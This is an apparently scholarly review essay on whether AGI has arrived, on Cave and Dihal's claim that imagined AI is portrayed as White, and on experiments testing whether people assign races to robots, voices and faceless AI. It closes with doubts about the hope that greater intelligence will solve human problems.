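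Their argument is convincing against anyone who wants one exact number. But a system that is better than another at everything is more capable on any scale that counts every ability, however the scale weights them. GPT-5 nearly fits this description, since it is better than GPT-4 at almost everything. Superintelligence means roughly this kind of superiority over people, so the concept requires each ability to come in degrees but doesn't require a total score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely, because a machine built so differently from us will probably always have some weaknesses that we lack. That is a prediction about technology, and the weaknesses might be too minor to matter.

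### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a commentary for *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They used a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the mental tasks a person can. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they graded the evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next expert performance such as gold medals in academic olympiads, and the highest revolutionary discoveries. They argued that leading models meet the first two and that hardly any people meet the third. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time.

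Their strongest point is that it would be unfair to require a machine to be perfect, since a person who misremembers things or cannot do every job still counts as intelligent. But they made the standard easier in places. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew a reply from Daniel Story, who pointed out that they defined general intelligence by what people can do and then dismissed the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards human beings. Another philosopher, Kenny Easwaran, pointed to their assumption that people have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nobody has it, which is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe.

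Tim Maudlin objected that good answers alone cannot prove intelligence, since an impossibly large table of stored replies could also produce them. This is a fair criticism of defining intelligence by behaviour, but stored replies have become a very implausible explanation of how current systems work. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where it must work out the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning between steps. The organisers of the test caution that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

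After Astra's release that September, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers who disagreed with them for opposite reasons. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models, because he regards generality as separate from how well a system performs. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than current models need.

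The case for saying that AGI exists is now strong by the definition in the *Nature* commentary, but weaker by OpenAI's, since Astra completed only 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of office work. Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous doesn't have to settle whether AGI exists. Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI by specific abilities, including one that could design and produce a pandemic virus and one that could run a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid. They note that these might come before or after AGI. A government could write its rules around those abilities without using the word "intelligence".

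## Why imagined AI is usually portrayed as White

Film-makers, advertisers and robot designers have to decide how an AI looks and sounds, since a definition of AI doesn't have to specify either. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argue that in the English-speaking West these people nearly always make the machine White. They write "White" for the race and "white" for the colour, since a white plastic robot is not obviously a White person. They explain the pattern with the sociologist Joe Feagin's idea of a white racial frame, the stereotypes, images and stories that place White people at the top of a racial hierarchy.

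### Robots, voices, stock images and films

Cave and Dihal describe their methods as qualitative. They chose telling examples and interpreted them, and did not count a representative sample.

For humanoid robots, "The Whiteness of AI" mostly quotes other researchers. The roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues observed that the main research robots, such as Nao and Pepper, have white surfaces and are "presumably White". Sophia, a talking robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, has a White woman's face. The paper also quotes Laurel Riek and Don Howard, who wrote that the vast majority of robots with realistic human features look "Asian or Caucasian", which shows that few look Black but not that most look White.

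Chatbots have no faces, so the evidence that they are portrayed as White comes from their language. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist, wrote in what one scholar called standard White middle-class English. While Apple was developing its assistant Siri, an employee working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". This is a single anecdote, and many Black Americans also speak standard English, but it suggests that some companies knowingly left out African American English. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes a later attempt to build a synthetic voice that sounds African American.

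To examine stock images, Cave and Dihal ran two Google searches on 13 April 2020, using the anonymous Tor browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. The search for "artificial intelligence" returned many abstract brains and circuits, along with two pictures of White human hands and two of white robots. The search for "artificial intelligence robot" returned mostly white humanoids.

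Cave and Dihal's film examples are the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner*, Sonny in *I, Robot*, Ava in *Ex Machina* and Maria in *Metropolis*, all played by White actors. White actors also voice the bodiless computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her*. As exceptions, they mention two recent television series, *Westworld* and *Humans*, which have androids of several races.

### White plastic and White characters

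*The White of the AI*, a dismissive reply published in Quillette in 2021, objects that Cave and Dihal's paper offers only 39 images, and that the 18 from the second search show fewer than ten different robots. It also argues that plastic is naturally white, so a white robot is no more White than a white fridge. The sample is indeed small, but the reply ignores most of the research that Cave and Dihal cite, and it lists Pepper and the androids of *Westworld* as omissions although the paper discusses both.

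A larger study of search results already existed. For *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) set 200 automated browsers to search for "artificial intelligence" on six search engines on the same day in February 2020. Two people classified the top 30 results. Most images on the Western engines suggested no race. Those that did were almost always White, and non-White images appeared only on the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. The study answers the complaint about sample size but not the one about plastic, because it followed Cave and Dihal in classifying robots made of white material as White.

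The best-known count of real robots, *Robotics has a race problem* (Sparrow, 2019), has the same limitation. It examined pictures of 125 humanoid robots from laboratories around the world.

| Surface | Robots |
|---|---|
| Entirely white | 61 |
| Almost entirely white | 21 |
| Mostly white | 8 |
| Silver | 16 |
| Blue, red, green or another bright colour | 14 |
| Grey | 2 |
| Black or brown | 3 |

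Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, concludes from the robots' shells rather than their faces that between 66% and 72% of the 125 robots are probably "racially coded as White". The lower figure includes the 82 robots in the first two rows, and the higher one adds those in the third.

Sparrow replies that White people's skin isn't literally white either, and that Western culture has long associated Whiteness with purity and with a clean, gleaming future. He also holds that a robot has a race if most people respond to it as though it had one, whatever its designer intended. Only experiments can test whether people respond this way.

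Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, which is mostly white with a black head, shows how uncertain such readings are. According to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, one critic thought that Tesla's first presentation of it evoked blackface and the fantasy of a controllable Black servant, whereas Sparrow reads the design as white. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia suspects that scholars who focus on race have started to see every robot as white. Even Bartneck, whose work Cave and Dihal rely on, says that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine" and warns against going too far.

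Film characters are much stronger evidence that imagined AI is portrayed as White than the white plastic shells of robots are. Arnold Schwarzenegger and Alicia Vikander, who have both played machines, are visibly White, whereas seeing a plastic shell as racially White requires a theory of race.

### Whether creators simply copy themselves

The simplest explanation is that White people made most of these films and robots. Cave and Dihal partly accept this, arguing that people who think of themselves as having no particular race will make a human-like machine White without noticing.

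Cave and Dihal think this can't be the whole explanation, because the same industries have often made aliens non-White. Ming the Merciless, the alien villain of the *Flash Gordon* comics from 1934, is an East Asian stereotype. Critics of the *Star Wars* prequels described Jar Jar Binks as a West Indian caricature and the slave trader Watto as an antisemitic one. Cave and Dihal conclude that making AI White is a choice that needs further explanation.

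The argument shows that White creators can imagine non-White beings, but not that they had a special reason to make AI White. An alien is supposed to be foreign, whereas a robot is usually the work of an engineer who resembles the author. A writer who thought of White people as normal would therefore have a reason to make an alien look different, but not a robot. Besides, many famous aliens look White, including Superman and Klaatu in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. Ming also counts against Cave and Dihal's own view that White audiences cannot imagine superior beings as non-White, because he is cunning, commands advanced weapons and nearly conquers the Earth.

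Portrayals from outside the English-speaking West mostly fit the simple explanation. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built a robot double of himself. Researchers in the United Arab Emirates named an Arabic-speaking robot Ibn Sina, after the medieval philosopher, and gave it olive skin, a grey beard and a turban. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), the Indian star Rajinikanth plays both a scientist and the android he builds. Quillette presents Ishiguro's robots as evidence against Cave and Dihal, but their claim covered only the English-speaking West. White shells are harder to explain this way, since Japanese companies also make robots with them, such as Honda's Asimo.

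A proper test would compare AI characters with human ones. Cave and Dihal note that 18% of Americans are Hispanic but that Hollywood has produced only one Hispanic robot, Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, whom a White actor voices. This shows that Hollywood leaves Hispanic people out, but not that it leaves them out of robot roles more than other roles. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) used software to classify over 300,000 images from five decades of popular culture and found that racial minorities appeared far less often than White people.

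If nine in ten leading roles went to White actors, for example, the chance that eight randomly chosen AI characters would all be White would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Cave and Dihal name eight films or film series with White machines, so a list like theirs would not be surprising even if producers cast AI as they cast everyone else. *Who makes AI?*, a later study by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, examined the 142 most influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 and found that only nine of the 116 AI researchers in them were women. Comparing the race of the machines with that of the human characters in those films would be a better test than listing examples.

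### Intelligence, professional work and power

Cave and Dihal's second explanation is that people imagine AI with qualities that the white racial frame assigns to White people. The first is intelligence, especially general intelligence. European thinkers often treated their own reasoning as universally valid and other peoples' as limited by their bodies and customs. The second is professional standing, since people expect AI to do the work of doctors and lawyers, and universities long kept people of colour out of those professions. The third is power. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, Dihal said that White culture "can't imagine being taken over by superior beings" who resemble races it has called inferior.

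The long history of ranking races by intelligence makes this explanation plausible. But Cave and Dihal overstate it when they write that to imagine an intelligent machine "is to imagine a White machine". A stereotype makes some images come to mind more easily without ruling out others. If intelligence matters in the way they suggest, intelligent machines should be portrayed as White more often than unintelligent ones.

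In *More than Skin Deep*, the philosopher Shelley Park (2021) agrees that AI is mostly portrayed as White but doubts that intelligence explains it. "Some white AI isn't intelligent," she writes, pointing out that White machines play very different parts. Some are children who have everything to learn, and Odi in *Humans* is an outdated android who malfunctions and loses his memory.

Portrayals of AI also differ by gender. Park sees 14 of the 18 robots in Cave and Dihal's second search as male. They have square jaws and seem lost in thought, and several pose like Rodin's *Thinker*. The products that companies sell, like Sophia and most voice assistants, tend to be female, helpful and patient. Many of their designers are men, which is a problem for the idea that designers copy themselves. Park suggests that these men are copying an idealised wife, daughter or secretary.

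In response, Cave and Dihal accept that White machines vary but argue that this variety is itself a privilege. White people stand for humanity in general, so a White character can be a genius, a thug or a fool without reflecting on other White people. Characters of colour get a few stereotyped roles. In *Ex Machina*, for example, the White android Ava is eloquent and outwits everyone, while the East Asian android Kyoko is a silent servant and the Black android Jasmine appears without a head.

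The reply is logically sound, because Cave and Dihal's claim that nearly all clever machines are White allows for White machines that aren't clever. But it leaves only clever or powerful non-White machines as possible counterexamples. Recent ones include Maeve, the Black android who leads a rebellion in *Westworld*, and the android officer whom Anthony Mackie plays in *Outside the Wire* (2021). Cave and Dihal welcome these as attempts to break the pattern, but only a count of such portrayals could show whether they are still exceptions.

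Cave and Dihal's readings of individual characters are also hard to check. Park thinks the Terminator, with his huge muscles and glowing red eyes, represents a "dark" savage threatening White humanity, while Cave and Dihal think the same muscles represent the White mind's mastery of the body. Neither side says what evidence would settle the matter.

The claim about narrower roles has some support from current AI. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot companions that had been given racial identities. Asian male characters scored as more submissive than White ones. In models with publicly available weights, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male characters scored as more aggressive than White ones. These differences in average scores don't show that the non-White characters had a narrower range of personalities. The 12 users interviewed for the study disagreed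 about which portrayals were stereotypes, so removing stereotypes may not be simple.

### White servants and robot slaves

Cave and Dihal's third explanation is that a White robot servant lets White people imagine a life of ease with no people of colour in it. Working-class women of colour do much of the cleaning and caring that gives wealthier people their leisure. Cave and Dihal cite the literary scholar Jennifer Rhee, who found that advertisements for household robots show White families enjoying their free time and leave out the women who now do the work.

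This is the most speculative of the three explanations. An advertisement for a dishwasher doesn't show a servant either, and its makers don't necessarily wish that servants of colour would disappear. Park thinks Cave and Dihal have misidentified the motive. In her view, servants of colour threaten White people's belief in their own innocence, and a white plastic servant helps to hide the exploitation. The exploitation continues, because the people who mine the materials and assemble the machines are often people of colour too.

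In an older tradition, the robot represents an enslaved underclass. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour and was introduced in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Sparrow told Scientific American that robots stood for oppressed, racialised workers from the start. Čapek did not give his robots dark skin, but some American engineers did. In 1930, Westinghouse exhibited "Rastus", a robot with black rubber skin and the features of a racist caricature. In a dissertation, Mayberry argues that anti-Blackness pervaded American robot stories from 1922 to 1942. Sparrow attributes the later, gleaming White robot to science fiction writers who imagined White people colonising the stars, and to engineers who grew up on those stories and built what they had read about.

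This history weakens Cave and Dihal's claim that science fiction has nearly always imagined AI as White since the nineteenth century. It also reveals a tension between their explanations. If the white racial frame casts people of colour as servants, obedient robots should be non-White. Cave and Dihal can say that a powerful machine is White because it is powerful, and that a servile one is White because of the wish to exclude people of colour, but together these explanations would fit almost any White machine.

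The two traditions leave designers with a dilemma. Sparrow argues that making all robots White leaves out most of humanity, but a Black or brown robot that obeys orders recalls slavery. He recommends robots that people will struggle to assign a race to, perhaps blue or green ones or ones that don't look human, although he worries that people may see any non-white servant as Black. Cave and Dihal reply that looking human often helps people trust a machine. They also suggest telling stories that openly criticise the stereotypes and portraying powerful machines as people of colour. Both suggestions suit fiction, where a writer can give an android any role. They don't help a company whose robot must obey its owner, so Sparrow's advice seems better for products.

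### Newer pictures of AI

White robots are much less common in newspapers than the search results suggest. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images that accompanied articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. In the year after ChatGPT's release, 45% of the objects pictured were people, usually those in the story, and 7% were robots, down from 16% in 2019. The researchers did not record race, but White robots could have made up at most 7% of the objects pictured that year. Newspapers in other countries may differ.

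Stock pictures of AI have a different cliché, a futuristic theme in dark blues and black. Getty Images' *Reimagining the Future of AI* reports that 70% of the company's popular AI pictures use this theme. Of the popular pictures without people, more than half show abstract points and lines of light. Getty Images' *From Humanoid to Human*, which cites Cave and Dihal, found that most of the popular pictures of people used by European technology companies showed White people.

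Image generators tend to depict AI as humanoid robots. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, tested Stable Diffusion soon after its release in 2022. For each of four prompts about AI, more than 90% of the images contained humanoid figures, compared with only 11 of the first 20 results on the stock photo site Shutterstock. The robots disappeared when the prompt was "machine learning" instead of "artificial intelligence". The test did not record race, but *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) did so for a simpler prompt. When researchers asked Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a picture of a "person", at least 70% of the results showed White people. Because the prompt didn't mention intelligence or power, this supports the simple explanation that people, and programs trained on their pictures, treat White as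 the default.

Newer image generators seem to use more varied colours but still depict AI as robots. A campaigner from Better Images of AI, a group that promotes more accurate pictures, says in Capacity's *AI's image problem* that "you might get an orange robot as well as a white robot". Cave and Dihal's complaint about colour doesn't apply to an orange robot, but the robot may still have a White person's features.

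### The harms Cave and Dihal predict

Cave and Dihal expect White portrayals of AI to do three kinds of harm. The first is to strengthen the prejudice behind them, by influencing who applies for jobs in AI and whom companies hire. Some evidence suggests that pictures can affect prejudice. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. People who saw racially varied AI-generated faces became less biased about race and gender, and people who saw uniform ones became more biased, even when the faces were labelled as artificial. But these were pictures of people, and a cartoon robot may have a much weaker effect.

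Quillette replies that AI is hardly a White industry, because many Indian and Chinese people work in it. This is a fair objection to Cave and Dihal's phrase "racially homogenous workforce", but the old stereotypes about intelligence disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants most, and the number of Indian and Chinese workers does not help them.

Cave and Dihal also fear that a White machine will rank above people of colour in a racial hierarchy, and that officials will therefore be too quick to trust its decisions about people of colour. People do sometimes defer too much to automated advice, but Cave and Dihal present the effect of race as speculation. Most software that decides on loans or benefits also has no face or voice that anyone could see as White.

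The third predicted harm is that these portrayals will centre the debate on White middle-class men, adding to the focus on professional jobs that Cave had already criticised. A more ordinary reason to worry about professional jobs is that language models are good at writing and programming but cannot clean a hotel room. To test whether the pictures also matter, researchers could give people the same article about AI with different illustrations and ask them whose jobs are most at risk.

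## Experiments on whether people see robots and AI as having a race

Some researchers have tested whether people will name a race for a robot or a voice at all. Others have tested whether people apply racial stereotypes to a machine that looks or sounds Black, White or Asian. A few have tested whether people associate AI in general with White people, even when it has no face or voice. Only this last kind of study directly tests Cave and Dihal's claim that people imagine intelligent machines as White, because someone could call a brown robot Black, and even be rude to it, without having any view about the race of AI in general.

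### Naming a machine's race

In 2018 Bartneck and colleagues showed people pictures of the research robot Nao in colours taken from light and dark human skin. When asked the robot's race, between 53% and 70% of participants named the one that matched its colour, although they could have answered "does not apply". This suggests that many people will assign a race to a robot when asked, but they might not have thought of race otherwise, and they might not see a race in a robot made of ordinary white plastic.

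People can also infer a robot's ethnicity from how it introduces itself. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent* describes an experiment in which a robot called Misty II introduced itself with cues such as its name, origin and accent. Participants identified the American version very accurately and the Chinese version moderately well. This is unsurprising because the cues included the robot's origin.

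People find it harder to identify a speaker's race when the voice gives no such clues. In *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS*, researchers at IBM built a synthetic voice from recordings of a Black professional speaker and played ten clips of it to people online. Listeners identified the speaker as White in 62% of the 713 usable ratings and as Black in 27%. For a comparable White voice, they answered White in 85% of ratings and Black in 2%. When other participants matched the first voice to a face, they chose a White face 58% of the time.

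Ten African American employees then heard the voice and recognised it as a Black woman's. They suggested that other listeners had expected a Black speaker to use slang or bad grammar, and one said that the developers had taken "a little bit of her Black away". They may be right, but these employees came from the focus groups that had helped to choose the speaker, so they knew what they were supposed to hear. Listeners rated one clip as Black 84% of the time and another only 11% of the time. Listeners who can't tell may guess White, because most Americans are White. The researchers also discarded about two thirds of the participants in the first study, mostly because they suspected them of being bots.

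People who use AI companions may not think about race much. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 American users, most of whom had never given a companion a race. One man who used Replika, an app with human-looking avatars, said he assumed that his was "just a random avatar". During the interviews, participants picked a race for a new chatbot and talked to two versions of it without knowing how they differed. One version was instructed to mention its race, and the other was instructed to have none. Nearly everyone preferred the version with no race, and some thought it was better at playing the race they had picked. They had just chosen a race from a menu, so they expected to notice it and did, even in answers written without one.

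### Stereotypes applied to robots and chatbots

Bartneck's team also tested whether people treat dark robots as they treat Black people. In the shooter task, participants see a figure holding either a gun or a harmless object and must decide at once whether to shoot. Scientific American reports that participants were quicker to shoot armed Black people than armed White people, and quicker to hold fire on unarmed White people than on unarmed Black people. They showed the same bias when the figures were dark and light robots.

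In a follow-up published in 2019, Arifah Addison, Bartneck and Kumar Yogeeswaran added a brown robot to the dark and light ones, and the bias disappeared. Perhaps seeing only two colours had encouraged people to sort the robots into black and white. The original effect is a poor basis for predicting how people will treat robots outside the lab, since adding one colour removed it.

In 2018, Megan Strait and colleagues analysed online comments on videos of three lifelike female robots and found more dehumanising remarks about the Black and Asian robots than about the White one. Nobody had asked the commenters about race, which makes this study more realistic than a shooting game. But there was only one robot of each race, so the researchers could not separate the effect of race from other differences between the robots. For example, the Black robot, Bina48, was only a head and shoulders.

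In 2022, however, Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and its stereotypically male or female traits, and reported that these had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed to categorize it as a robot rather than as a member of a human group. The study could have missed a small bias, but its result makes it less likely that people automatically apply human racial stereotypes to any robot with dark skin.

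In one experiment, a racial stereotype about people reversed for chatbots. Nicole Davis and colleagues had people book a trip to New York and bargain over the price with a chatbot. GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* explains that every participant dealt with the same program, behind an avatar drawn to look Black, Asian or White. When asked about people, many participants repeated the stereotype that Black people are less competent than White people. But they rated the Black chatbot the most competent of the three, according to the University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions*. They may have expected less of it and been impressed when it bargained well, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Either way, researchers can't assume that a stereotype about people applies unchanged to machines.

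### Cooperating with an agent trained on one group's data

A machine can have a racial association even if it doesn't look or sound like a person. In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, Dulam and Dancy (2025) had people play a computer game with an AI partner. Every partner ran the same route-finding program, but the researchers told participants that it had learned by observing Black people, White people, or people whose race was not specified. Some participants also saw a photograph of a Black or White person.

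The player and the AI had to corner a pig on a small grid. Catching it earned 25 points, leaving by an exit earned 5, and each move lost 1. Chasing the pig was worthwhile only if the partner helped, so a player who distrusted the AI could take the safe 5 points instead. In the 935 records that Dulam and Dancy analysed, players in every condition caught the pig in roughly 60 to 70% of rounds and took the exit in about 9 to 12%.

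The supposed race of the training data had no significant overall effect on scores, but its effect differed between groups of players. Black players, and players who were neither Black nor White, scored lower in some of the conditions with a "Black" agent. Dulam and Dancy also conclude that all groups preferred the agents described as White, but they base this on their sorting of written comments, and it conflicts with their report that White players found the "Black" agents marginally more cooperative.

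The agent without a stated race is more informative about what people assume by default. Both Black and White players reacted worse to it than to the agents with a stated race. If they had assumed it was White, they should have treated it like the "White" agents. This is only weak evidence against a White default, because the descriptions may have differed in other ways, such as how much they made the AI sound like a person.

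### Choosing robots for four jobs

He, Zhang and Barfield (2026) report the largest recent experiments on robot colour in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*. They recruited 1,038 Americans, about a quarter each Black, Latino, White and Asian. In the first experiment, 421 of them saw pictures of a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field, with no people in them. For each place they chose one of six robots that were identical except for colour. Four colours came from photographs of human faces, and the other two were silver and teal. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each robot.

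| Job | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Hospital | 27.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Tutoring | 23.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 30.6 |
| Sports | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

People clearly preferred light robots for the hospital and for tutoring, and darker ones for construction and sport. He and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes that link White people with professional work, Asian people with academic ability, Latinos with manual labour and Black people with athletics. Only the hospital and sport choices fit these stereotypes. If medium skin stands for Asian and brown for Latino, as it does in their analysis, people should have preferred medium robots for tutoring and brown ones for construction, but they preferred light and dark ones. A cruder association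 of light skin with mental work and dark skin with physical work would fit better.

White participants were the least likely to choose the light robot for the hospital, at 17%, and Asian participants were the most likely, at 38%, so people did not simply favour robots of their own colour either.

The preferences might also have nothing to do with race. Hospitals use white coats and white sheets because dirt shows on them, and builders avoid white clothes for the same reason. There was no plain white robot, so a participant who wanted one had to choose one with a light skin tone. *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) analysed people's explanations for their choices and found many of this kind. One person chose a light robot for the hospital because "White color looks cleaner". An AI model sorted 4,146 explanations into categories, agreeing with human coders on 83% of a sample. It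 classed 52% as practical and only 1.2% as openly about identity, such as the remark that most athletes are Black.

He and colleagues suspect that the practical reasons often hide a bias that people don't recognise in themselves. They concede that they inferred this from the pattern of choices and did not measure motives. People would have made the same choices if the practical reasons they wrote down were their real ones.

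He and colleagues made a prediction that could help to show whether people were responding to race or just to colour. The robots came in five shapes, from a limbless machine to one with a full human outline. If people were thinking of race, their choices should have depended more on skin tone when the robot looked more human, because a machine with no human features is unlikely to suggest a race. The statistical models did not confirm this prediction. However, the share of people who explained their choice by saying that a robot should look neutral or should not have a human skin tone rose from 2.5% for the least human shape to 10.6% for the most human one. Some people evidently noticed race when the robot resembled a person, and tried to avoid it.

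### The effect of seeing a human worker first

In the second experiment, 617 other people saw pictures of the same places with a worker in each. Two of the four workers fitted the stereotype for the job, such as a Latino builder or a Black athlete, and two did not, such as a White builder or an Asian athlete. People chose the robot whose colour matched the worker 19.2% of the time when the worker fitted the stereotype and 6.9% of the time when the worker did not.

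A statistical model of these choices, which allowed for differences between participants, estimated that the odds of a match were 5.93 times as high with a stereotypical worker. Scientific American wrote that people who saw these workers were nearly six times more likely than the first group to choose a matching robot. But 19.2% is only 2.8 times 6.9%, and both percentages come from the second experiment.

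A bigger problem is that most of this gap existed before anyone saw a worker. A person who sees a White hospital worker makes a match by choosing the light robot, which was the most popular choice for the hospital anyway. A person who sees an Asian athlete has to choose the medium robot, which few people wanted on a sports field. The first experiment shows how often people chose the same colours when there were no workers. For the colours that match the stereotypical workers (brown for construction, light for the hospital, medium for tutoring and dark for sport), the average is

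(11.9 + 27.9 + 9.3 + 20.0) / 4 ≈ 17.3%

For the other workers, the figure is either 6.7% or 7.8%, because the two papers differ on which race appeared in the hospital and which in the tutoring session. Seeing a stereotypical worker therefore seems to have raised the matching rate by about two percentage points, from 17.3% to 19.2%, and seeing an unexpected worker changed it by about one point at most.

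A fairer comparison keeps the job and the robot's colour the same and changes only the worker. He and colleagues report that people chose the dark robot for sport more often after seeing a Black athlete than after seeing an Asian one, with similar shifts for the other jobs. This is their best evidence that a worker's race influences the choice of robot. It suggests a real but modest effect, which the figure of nearly six does not describe.

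The popularity of the silver and teal robots is a more solid result. They received about half of the choices, compared with the third expected if people had chosen at random. This supports Sparrow's advice to make robots in colours that no person's skin has, at least where people don't mind a robot looking like a machine. He and his colleagues note that researchers still need to test whether such colours stop people from inferring a race.

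### Whether the results hold outside the laboratory

The anthropologist Obadia doubts that these experiments reveal much about ordinary life. He has watched people meet real robots in Europe and Asia, and race has not emerged as a significant factor. In Scientific American, he warns that findings may not carry over "from images to embodied robots", and that the results of He and colleagues reflect a specifically American racial context.

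Obadia is right that people in the shooter task and in He and colleagues' experiments reacted to images on a screen, and nobody had to work beside the robot they picked. But fieldwork can miss bias too. The shooter task measures differences of a fraction of a second, which an observer in a hospital lobby would not notice, and people who distrust a robot because of its colour are unlikely to say so.

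His objection about America is harder to assess. People elsewhere also favour machines that seem to belong to their own group. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent* cites an earlier experiment in which Germans preferred a robot they believed came from Germany to one they believed came from Turkey. But this preference was about nationality, so it doesn't show that American ideas about Black, White, Latino and Asian people apply in Germany or Japan.

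### Whether people think of AI itself as White

The psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz tested whether people see AI as White. Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* describes their plan for a series of survey experiments on this question and on whether seeing AI as White affects people's trust in it and their beliefs about its fairness and its effect on jobs. They published results in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026). According to *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026), participants in the United States, Japan and India tended to see AI systems as White even when the systems had no face, voice, name or body. People who saw AI this way also tended to trust its recommendations more.

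These results are the best evidence so far for Cave and Dihal's central claim. White plastic cannot explain them, because there was no robot to look at. The idea that people imagine a machine as someone like themselves cannot explain them either, at least in Japan and India. The results also weaken Obadia's objection that the whole subject is American, and they give some support to Cave and Dihal's fear that people will trust a machine more because they think of it as White. However, people may instead think of a machine as White because they trust it, or both may depend on something else, such as admiration for American technology companies.

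Written language shows a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* combines experiments with an analysis of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Comparing the list for "AI" with the lists for words about social groups shows which groups people tend to write about in the same way as AI. The list for "AI" was closer to those for dominant groups. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* similarly describes the usual image of AI and its users as prestigious, wealthy, white, masculine and young.

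None of this shows that people see AI as White because they think of it as intelligent. The heads of the best-known AI companies are mostly rich White men, so people who read the news would associate AI with such men even if they had no stereotypes about intelligence. The other traits on the list also support this explanation, since wealth and youth fit the technology industry better than a traditional idea of a powerful mind.

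Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the same faceless program to different people as brilliant or simple, and as made by an American or a Japanese company. If Cave and Dihal are right about intelligence, people should see the brilliant program as White more often than the simple one, whichever company made it. If the association comes from the industry, the company's nationality should matter more than how intelligent the program is said to be.

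## The hope that more intelligence will solve human problems

Cave thinks the history of intelligence affects what people expect AI to achieve as well as how they picture it. His main example is a 2014 newspaper article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", and that magnifying this intelligence with AI might end disease and poverty. According to Cave, about 8,000 people, including Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, signed an open letter that repeated the claim.

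Hassabis has built a company around a similar idea. In 2016 he said that he wanted to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", including climate change. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, he described the same two steps to the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026. Earlier that year he predicted that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

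### What the claim about civilisation means

The sentence about civilisation could mean that people needed intelligence to build it, that intelligence alone was enough, or that a lack of intelligence now holds it back.

People needed intelligence to build civilisation, but they also needed cooperation and a great deal of physical work. It is as true to say that everything civilisation offers is a product of human cooperation as to say that it is a product of human intelligence. If the claim about intelligence means only that intelligence was necessary, it gives no reason to expect more from extra intelligence than from extra cooperation.

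Cave mainly disputes the idea that intelligence was enough. The high value that earlier writers put on industry and virtue is fairly weak evidence for his view, since eighteenth-century moralists may have been wrong about what makes a society flourish. He has better evidence from Ian Deary, a psychologist who has spent his career studying intelligence. Deary writes that the tests "do not measure creativity or wisdom", and that they also miss leadership, cool-headedness and altruism. Cave concludes that the sentence is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent.

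Deary's list describes what IQ tests leave out, however, and AI developers want systems that can do more than pass those tests, such as write novels and negotiate. Vallor (2024) makes a related objection in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that is harder to answer this way. She asks how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She is right that the word "superhuman" promises too much. But how much these gaps matter depends on the problem, since a patient who needs a new antibiotic doesn't need its designer to have empathy.

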